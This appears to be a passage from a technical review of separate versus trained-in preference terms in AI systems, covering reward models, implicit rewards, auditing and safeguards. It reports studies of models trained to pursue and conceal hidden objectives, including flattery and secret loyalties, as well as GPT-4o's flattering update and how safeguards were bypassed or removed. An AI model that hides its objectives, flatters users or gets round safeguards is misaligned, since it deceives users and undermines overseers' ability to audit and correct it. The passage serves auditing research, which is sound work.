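| Helpfulness, 0.246 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Enough detail, 0.235 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Factuality, 0.187 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Total of the three | 1.23 | 0.71 |

From these three features alone, the model would predict that people choose the correct answer only 63% of the time. The invented answer is at least as detailed, and the model gives detail more weight than factuality. A developer can object to these coefficients, which would be impossible with a single unexplained score.

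Go and colleagues trained the models on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, Anthropic's dialogues (HH-RLHF) and a set of online questions and answers (SHP). They scored the features with either GPT-3.5 or the smaller Flan-T5-XL, and compared the models with a standard reward model built on Flan-T5-XL. To test over-optimisation, they treated an existing reward model's scores as the true measure of quality, trained the other models on its choices, and used each to select the best of up to 256 answers. As the number of answers grew, the standard model's scores rose well above the true scores. The gap was smaller for the models with named features, and it appeared at a larger number of answers.

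They also had another language model, Claude 2, compare the best of 16 answers with a randomly chosen one:

| Reward model | Win rate, dialogues | Win rate, online questions |
|---|---|---|
| Named features, scored by GPT-3.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Named features, scored by Flan-T5-XL | 74% | 58% |
| Standard, built on Flan-T5-XL | 59% | 56% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models built on Flan-T5-XL. Named features clearly helped on the dialogues, but the difference on the online questions is within the margin of error. Scoring 16 answers on 13 separate features also takes 208 runs of the scoring model instead of 16.

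A team member's summary, also called *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, argues that a model with only 13 adjustable numbers is very hard to exploit. That is true of the regression, but each feature score still comes from a large neural network, so an answer that merely sounds factual can earn a high factuality score. The summary acknowledges that people must choose the features, and that the human judgements used to fit the coefficients can favour flattery or an authoritative tone over truth.

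The feature names also need checking. With Flan-T5-XL, "fail-to-consider-context" has the largest coefficient, +0.420. A high score on this feature apparently means that an answer does consider the context, because good answers score higher on it than bad ones in the published examples. Taken literally, the name would imply that people like answers that ignore the context.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) extracts features from the reward model instead of choosing them in advance. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responded to calculation and programming, another to privacy and respect. There were too many features for people to interpret, so GPT-4o read texts that activated each one and wrote a description. Inspection based on these descriptions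 therefore depends on the accuracy of GPT-4o's guesses.

### Reading the preference out of a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuned models can be inspected too, through the implicit reward, which is the log of the ratio between an output's probability after training and its probability before. How useful this is depends partly on whether the implicit reward works as well as a separate reward model.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained separate and implicit reward models on the same comparisons, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They then checked how often each kind ranked the human-preferred answer higher. On data like the training data, the two were about equal, with the separate reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other data, the separate model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments,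 and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that implicit rewards depend more on an answer's exact words than separate reward models do. Training that raises the probability of one answer may leave the probability of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. Implicit rewards therefore did worse than separate reward models when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. They did as well or better when the subject changed from general instructions to mathematics or code.

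Razin and colleagues also tested whether a model's implicit reward can identify good answers that the model can't write. They trained a small model to identify Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward picked the correct route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the model never wrote a correct route. Someone who inspected the model only by sampling its answers would have missed its ability to identify correct routes.

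Poor generalisation matters less for inspection than for training, which needs a reward that accurately reflects what people prefer. An inspector wants to know how fine-tuning changed a particular model, and the log-ratio measures that change exactly, including any mistakes it introduced. If the implicit reward drops when somebody paraphrases an answer, fine-tuning favoured the original wording.

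Raw log-ratios are hard to read, however, because the largest ones often belong to tokens that neither model would use. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, therefore multiply each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

½ · (p + q) · (log q − log p)

A token that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score of about 0.000003, while one that rises from 20% to 40% has a log-ratio of 0.69 and a weighted score of 0.21. To test the weighted score, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a model to favour ten words about authority. The score recovered those words better than any alternative they tried.

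### Looking for a hidden objective

A harder test is to find a preference that somebody has deliberately concealed. Marks and colleagues (2025) set up such a test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, and *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The model's training included 52 false claims about what reward models score highly, such as recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to hide the resulting objective. Teams of researchers then tried to uncover it, and some failed even after tens of hours of work.

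Kocher and colleagues tried a simple form of the implicit reward on an open copy of this model, built on Llama 3.3 70B.

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the hidden objective. By default the method uses the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose raw scores fine-tuning raised most.
3. Count which tokens appear on these lists most often.

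The top tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims. They included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that is the subject of one false claim) and several spellings of "AI", the theme that connects all the claims. Spanish and multilingual texts also produced words for colours, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish.

Kocher and colleagues could match these tokens to the claims because they had the full list of claims. An auditor without it would see "math" or "population" and still have to work out what the model does with them. A second version of the method groups tokens that tend to rise together. On a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments, it mostly separated the two subjects, although "Cake" also appeared in the coding group. An auditor can therefore sometimes sort a fine-tuned model's implicit reward by topic, but nobody can split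 it exactly into the original preferences.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on a larger scale. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per attempt.

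The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0% by having another model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that examined the target's internal activity helped less, and one of them lowered the rate to 22.3%. The best tool worked in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but helped much less on those trained on examples of it. Unlike diff mining, none of the tools compared the model with its original version.

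Sheshadri and colleagues built their models in a way that gives some support to separation. They stored the behaviour in one set of weight changes and the training against confession in another, then added the two together. Before the second set was added, the models often confessed when asked directly. An auditor who had the two sets separately could leave out the second and ask the model about its behaviour, though a developer with something to hide would be unlikely to provide them.

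These audits all concern preferences trained into weights. None tested the same objective as a separate term, so they don't show how much easier it would be to find in that form. A developer could also hide an objective inside a neural reward model with a harmless name.

### What the base model brings

The largest numbers in the log entry at the start of this section are the base log-probabilities. The runner-up's is 1.5 higher than the winner's, and none of the added terms explains why. The base model learned tendencies from its training text, and an auditor who inspects only the added terms will miss them.

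Christian and colleagues (2026) measured one such difference. Llama models give relatively more weight to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while Gemma models favour words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The researchers compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models using the weighted implicit reward for the "greatest thing ever" question, and in every pair "Freedom" leaned towards Llama and "Love" towards Gemma. A preference term that scores the two words equally would leave this difference unchanged.

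Separate reward models often contain the same dispositions, because developers usually build them from language models. Across ten existing reward models, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring tokens on Gemma-based models concerned relationships, and none concerned achievement. On Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 concerned relationships and 2.3 concerned achievement. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both families on the same comparisons. The gap narrowed early in training but did not close with 77,000 comparisons. Roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it, but a similar gap remained between Qwen and the other two families. A label such as "trained on public preference data" therefore doesn't fully describe what a reward model scores highly.

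### Editing features inside the model

Some newer methods work on the base model's internal features. Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, use sparse autoencoders to steer a model without changing its weights. They first use 61,000 comparisons to record which features are more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones for different kinds of prompt. For each new prompt, the software looks up the features associated with rejected answers and turns them down wherever they become active.

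The table compares this with DPO. Language models judged both benchmarks, and higher is better.

| Model | MT-Bench: DSPA, DPO | AlpacaEval: DSPA, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.39, 4.36 | 19.3, 15.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.02, 5.05 | 20.0, 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.86, 5.52 | 17.8, 24.6 |

On MT-Bench, DSPA roughly matches DPO on the Gemma models and does clearly worse on Qwen. On AlpacaEval, the unmodified Gemma-2-9B scored 21.1, higher than it did with either method. The DPO models had only limited tuning.

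The software can log every feature it changes and the token at which it does so. Wedgwood and colleagues examined these features and found that most concerned style and the organisation of the text. This finding is useful for auditing because it suggests that the method learned more from the comparisons about how answers sound than about what they contain. They caution, however, that people may not be able to interpret a logged feature reliably.

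Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that the company's Steerling-8B model was built to pass every output through readable concepts that a developer can suppress. A developer can also copy the concept pattern of a refusal onto a harmful request. The company claims these controls cut the rate of harmful answers from 80% to 29%, a larger effect than fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. But the fine-tuned model was a version of LLaMA-8B, so the difference may come partly from the model rather than the method. The test also used only harmful categories of prompt, so it doesn't show how often the system would refuse harmless ones.

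Guide Labs also matches outputs to similar passages in the 1.35 trillion tokens of training text. A match can suggest where a disposition came from, but similarity alone does not prove that the passage caused the output.

### Safe parts with an unsafe sum

An auditor can inspect every term correctly and still approve a bad system. Suppose one term gives a reward of 3 to short answers, another gives a reward of 3 to direct answers (those without caveats), and both terms have a strength of 1. A short, direct answer gets both rewards. It is also the riskiest kind because it is a bare assertion, so the auditor limits such answers to 10% of the total.

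| Kind of answer | Base model | Brevity term only | Directness term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with caveats | 60% | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| Short, with caveats | 19% | 76% | 4% | 23% |
| Long, direct | 19% | 4% | 76% | 23% |
| Short, direct | 2% | 8% | 8% | 49% |

Each term passes the audit when used alone, producing 8% bare assertions, but the two together produce 49%. Neither term contains an error. Each multiplies the weight of a bare assertion by about 20, so together they multiply it by about 400.

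Separate terms let the auditor predict this before launch by sampling answers from the base model, scoring them with both terms, and reweighting each answer by the exponential of its total score. A thousand samples would contain about 20 bare assertions, enough for a rough estimate. If the base model produced them only once in a million answers, the sample would almost certainly contain none, and the auditor would miss the problem.

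Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar problem in real training. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model, with and without a length penalty added to the reward. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the side effects came from adding it.

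They also prove that an auditor cannot detect this kind of failure from scores on a fixed set of answers, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. The combined reward changes which answers the system produces, while the answers in the test set stay the same. They examined 30 published methods for correcting reward models and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out the problem.

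OpenAI had a comparable experience in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Results from its standard tests and a trial with users looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company began withdrawing the update three days after launch.

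Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the answers that the combined reward produces. They recommend starting from at least two models and tracking several traits at once, such as length, confidence and flattery. A developer who keeps the terms separate can generate these answers without a training run, for instance with best-of-N sampling.

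## Whether separate terms are easier to change and remove

When an inspection finds a fault in a preference, the developer has to change or remove that preference. With separate terms, the developer can replace or delete one component, but with fine-tuning they have to train the whole model again, starting from either saved earlier weights or the current ones.

### Changing one term

Anthropic made a change of this kind in August 2026. Its model Claude Fable 5 runs alongside safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for requests and answers on dangerous subjects. When a classifier flags one, a less capable Claude model answers instead. At launch, the biology classifier blocked almost every biology question, including everyday ones about lab results and symptoms.

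Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the repair, which did not require retraining Fable 5 itself. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still caught harmful material and professional research with possible harmful uses. In Anthropic's tests, biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often.

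Deciding what to block and testing the result would have taken as much work if the preference had been trained into the weights. The separate classifier saved work because the large model didn't have to be retrained, which also limited the side effects. A new biology classifier can send the wrong questions to the weaker model, but it can't change how Fable 5 writes code. Fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others, as Azarbal and colleagues found with medical advice.

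Developers save more effort if a separate preference term still works after they replace the base model, which the leading companies do several times a year. Developers who train preferences into the weights have to repeat that training for every new base model.

### Moving a term to a new language model

A reward model that scores finished text can score any model's answers, so best-of-N works with a new base model without adaptation, although the scores may be less accurate for the new model's style. Terms that act on each token are harder to transfer to a new base. Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning can transfer them, but they run three models at every step: the new base, the old base and the tuned version of the old base.

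Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Reward Tuning*, reduced this to two by training the difference between the old models directly:

1. Freeze the old base model and make a copy of it to serve as the reward model, which outputs one number for each token in the vocabulary.
2. For each position in the training texts, add these numbers to the base model's log-probabilities and normalise.
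3. Adjust only the reward model, so that the combination gives the correct next token a higher probability. This is the usual loss for fine-tuning on examples.
4. When a new base model arrives, add the same reward model's numbers to the new model's log-probabilities.

The training data were examples of following instructions, not comparisons between answers. Chijiwa and colleagues moved the terms to larger models in the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Falcon 3 families, and from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 to several sizes of the newer Qwen2.5. Portable reward tuning was about as accurate as emulated fine-tuning on school mathematics and following instructions, and faster. The table shows the average time to generate one token.

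| Old model and new base | New base alone | Emulated fine-tuning | Portable reward tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B | 26.0 ms | 39.8 ms | 27.8 ms |
| Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3 8B | 17.1 ms | 24.4 ms | 22.7 ms |

Portable reward tuning also uses less memory than emulated fine-tuning. In a test that replaced one image classifier with another of the same size, it needed 1.88 gigabytes, compared with 2.29 for emulated fine-tuning and 1.46 for a fine-tuned model. Its training took 20% to 30% longer per batch than ordinary fine-tuning because the frozen base also has to run.

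The old and new models must share a vocabulary, because the reward model's 500th number has to refer to the same token in both. This rules out most moves between different companies' models. Chijiwa and colleagues also prove that if the KL divergence between the two base models is at most ε, that between the composed systems is at most on the order of √ε, provided that no token's exponentiated reward is too far above the average. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the new base is similar to the old one, which is also when replacing it matters least.

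A reward model trained with one base model may not suit another, because it learns to correct the first one's particular shortcomings. Suppose the old base gives the right token a probability of 20%, but the target based on the training data is 80%. The reward model learns to multiply the odds by 16. If the new base already gives that token 60%, the same reward model raises it to 96%. Overshooting the target does little harm when the token is a step in a calculation, but it would make an already cautious model too cautious.

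A transferred term can also make the new model worse. When Chijiwa and colleagues moved a term from the 1-billion-parameter Falcon 3 to the 7- and 10-billion-parameter versions, the larger models got worse at writing code. Training had hardly improved the small model's coding, so the term contained little information about code and acted as noise. A developer who reuses a term avoids training a new one but still has to test it on the new base model.

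### Moving a preference to a larger image model

In September 2026, Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, transferred preferences between image generators. They worked with flow models, close relatives of diffusion models in which the network predicts a velocity v, the direction and speed at which a noisy image should move. Their method, AlignGraft, takes a small model before and after reinforcement learning and adds the difference to a large model that has never been trained on the reward:

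v = vlarge + w · (vtuned − vuntuned)

This is emulated fine-tuning for images, with an adjustable strength w. The simple sum follows from the relation between the velocity and the score:

1. For a noisy image z at noise level t, the score is −[z + (1 − t)·v]/t. Only v differs between models that add noise in the same way.
2. Subtracting the untuned model's score from the tuned model's cancels z and leaves −(1 − t)/t times the difference between their velocities.
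3. Adding w times this to the large model's score has the same effect as adding w times the velocity difference to its velocity, because the factor −(1 − t)/t appears on both sides and cancels.

The strength therefore doesn't need to be adjusted between noise levels. The sum is exact at each level, but the sequence of levels still has the mismatch that affects other products of diffusion models.

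The table uses GenEval for how well images match their prompts and HPS v2.1 for predicted human preference. Higher is better on both.

| Small pair and large model | Measure | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Large alone | Large with the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 2.5 to 8 billion parameters | GenEval | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 2.5 to 8 billion | HPS v2.1 | 0.300 | 0.332 | 0.307 | 0.336 |
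| FLUX.1-dev to FLUX.1-Krea, equal size | HPS v2.1 | 0.309 | 0.346 | 0.305 | 0.331 |
| Wan-Fun video, 1.3 to 14 billion | HPS v2.1 | 0.224 | 0.278 | 0.229 | 0.284 |

On GenEval, the large model improved most at placing objects correctly, where its score rose from 0.28 to 0.91, but the small tuned model still scored higher overall. The transfer recovered 70% of the small pair's gain on FLUX and all of it on the video models, where motion quality stayed about the same.

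These are strong results for a model whose weights never changed. But Xie and colleagues did not train the large models on the same rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how much quality a developer loses by transferring. All the scores also come from automatic judges. For most rewards, quality peaked at a strength between 2 and 4. Beyond that, the term trained on human preferences produced gaudy colours, and the GenEval term put objects on plain white backgrounds, which apparently scored higher.

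The large and small models must share text encoders, a way of adding noise and a latent space (the compressed form in which they process images). A new generation of large models with a different latent space would need a new pair of small models. The pair also has to run at every step, which, judging by parameter counts, adds about 60% to the computation for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 20% for the video model.

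Xie and colleagues use two checks to confirm that the software works. If the tuned and untuned small models are identical, the large model's output must be unchanged to the last bit. If the untuned small model replaces the large one and w = 1, the output must match the tuned small model's.

### Undoing a trained preference

Deleting a separate term restores the base model exactly, but it doesn't affect models that have learned from the composed system's output. If the developer has distilled that output into a student model, the preference is also in the student's weights.

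To remove a fine-tuned preference without going back to saved weights, a developer has to train the current model against it, and several experiments show that this can leave traces behind.

Alignment seems easy to undo in general, but removing one preference while keeping the others requires a more selective change. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that further fine-tuning tends to pull aligned models back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. The decline was fast until a model had returned to that behaviour, then slowed sharply, and the tendency was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), summarising the same experiments, adds that training a model out of its alignment consistently gave a lower loss than training the alignment in.

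Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour and weights separately in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. They made small edits to the weights of five chat models, one to reduce how often the models refused harmful requests and another to shorten their answers. They then fine-tuned the edited models on a general set of instructions and answers, in which about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. Each cell below gives the value before the edit, after the edit and after fine-tuning.

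| Model | Refusal rate | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97%, 8%, 63% | 82, 53, 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96%, 1%, 51% | 170, 85, 70 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98%, 4%, 45% | 130, 76, 64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99%, 12%, 86% | 31, 17, 27 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60%, 4%, 62% | 127, 72, 128 |

On average, fine-tuning removed 69% of the edit's effect on refusals. The effect on length remained in full in the Llama models and disappeared in SOLAR. Reinforcement learning on different data removed only 2% of the effect on refusals and none of the effect on length. The data and the training therefore strongly affect how much of a behaviour comes back, even when nobody is trying to restore it.

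In the weights, however, fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, and never more than 0.8%. It restored the old behaviour by making other changes that compensated for the edit. Glass and colleagues studied direct edits, so a preference learned through training might behave differently.

The two-weight network from the discussion of merging shows how this can happen. Its score is a·b, and both weights start at 1. A preference raises a to 2, which doubles the score. Later training lowers b to 0.5, and the score returns to 1. Anyone who tests the score will conclude that the preference is gone. But a is still 2 and b is now 0.5, so any other output that depends on either weight has changed.

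The remaining traces can also make it easier for the old behaviour to return. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models towards a behaviour, reversed it with further training and then trained them towards it again. The models learned it faster the second time. This happened with safety training, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of texts.

Their explanation is that the first round changes which good answers the model would give, as well as how often it gives one. Suppose two models each give a good answer 10% of the time, so they score the same on a test that only counts good answers. The first model spreads this 10% evenly over ten wordings. The second, because of its earlier training, puts nine tenths of it on the wording used in the training data. In the simplest version of Huang and colleagues' formula, with bad answers also spread over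 ten wordings, the next training step raises the share of good answers about five times as much in the second model.

The same applies to unwanted behavior that a developer has trained out of a model. It may seem to be gone but return quickly if later training data contains a little of it. Deleting a separate preference term leaves nothing in the base model that could speed up relearning.

### Who can delete the term

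Exact removal is a drawback when the term is a safeguard, because whoever runs the system can remove it. Two methods for preventing unsafe images use nearly the same formula but differ in whether the safeguard can be removed in this way.

Schramowski and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, left the image generator's weights unchanged and added a guidance term. Let c be the user's prompt and u a written description of unsafe content, such as violence and nudity. At each step, the software follows

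ε(xt) + w · [ε(xt, c) − ε(xt)] − w · μ · [ε(xt, u) − ε(xt)]

The first two parts are ordinary classifier-free guidance, and the third steers away from u. The factor μ is zero wherever the prompt's prediction is far enough from the unsafe one, so harmless images change little. The software can also skip the third part in the first few steps, which preserves the overall layout. An operator can strengthen or weaken the third part, or rewrite u to cover something else, without any training. The extra prediction raises the number of network runs per step from two to three.

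Gandikota and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, objected that anyone with the weights can simply leave such a term out. They therefore trained it into the model. Using a frozen copy of the original to compute the target, they fine-tuned the model so that its prediction for the unwanted concept u became

ε(xt) − η · [ε(xt, u) − ε(xt)]

where η sets the strength. When a user asks for u, the new model steers away from it by itself. This is a form of guidance distillation, and it needs no collection of images because the target comes from the original model's own predictions. The result was about as effective against sexual images as Safe Latent Diffusion, and as training a model on censored data.

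Erasure is less convenient than a guidance term because each new concept needs another round of training, and nobody can restore an erased concept for a legitimate user without the original weights. The operator can end the style suppression that Lu and colleagues built from separate models by dropping the term. Erasure is also not always permanent, as researchers have repeatedly found that erased concepts can be recovered.

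### Hosted models

When a company runs the model on its own computers, users see only the output and can't delete a term. Anthropic relies on this to offer one model in two forms, which it calls "the same underlying model" in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, reports that Mythos lacks those safeguards. The two products therefore differ in their safeguards and access rules, but share the same weights and the values that Anthropic trains into Claude.

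A filter is the extreme case of the set energies that Dai and Du use for logical operations. It gives infinite energy to the outputs it blocks, so they have zero probability however high their other rewards. By contrast, a strong enough helpfulness term can outweigh an ordinary harmlessness term. A filter has no useful strength setting, so the developer adjusts it by changing which outputs it blocks.

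If a classifier blocks a request outright, every possible answer has infinite energy. The normaliser Z is then zero and the formula defines no distribution, so the system has to return something else, which for Fable is an answer from another model. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) named Claude Opus 4.8 as the substitute and said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

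Separate safeguards also let Anthropic respond quickly. Soon after launching Fable 5, Anthropic had to withdraw it because of US export controls prompted by a technique for bypassing the safeguards. The model returned on 1 July, three weeks after its launch, with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

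The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, recalls that many users thought the model had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking company found within a day that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. For the 5.1 versions, released in September, Anthropic itself reported that Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, because the cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the system ran on the substitute model, so the safety of this kind of filter depends on the model that answers in its place.

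For hosted models, separate terms are the better place for rules that change often or differ between users. The developer can correct them in weeks and lift them for a hospital or a security team without maintaining a second set of weights. But the public has to trust the company, because the company can weaken or delete a term as easily as improve it, and users may notice only a change in quality. If someone stole the weights, the classifiers' protection would also be lost because they are separate systems, though what Anthropic has trained into the model would remain.

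### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them decides which terms to run, so a safeguard meant to restrain those people has to be in the weights. The developer can train preferences into the weights, and can also remove dangerous material, such as texts about cyberattacks, from the training data so that the model learns less about the subject.

Nobody can switch this measure off, because it has no separate component to delete. It is also much less precise than a filter. A model that is good at programming may still work out an attack it never read about. The measure applies equally to attackers and to people defending their own systems, and the developer can't offer defenders a fuller version, as Anthropic does with Mythos, without training another model. The developer also can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.

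Measures built into published weights can also weaken after release. People who download a model often fine-tune it for their own purposes, and the experiments by Glass and colleagues show that ordinary training can accidentally reverse much of a built-in behaviour. Publishers therefore have to treat training and data filtering as obstacles to misuse and assume, when deciding whether to release a model, that some users will overcome them.

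Separate terms are still useful when a model's weights are published, if the person running the model wants the preference. A school that downloads a model can add a term for simple language, adjust it for each class and delete it later, and the school has no reason to evade a term it chose itself.
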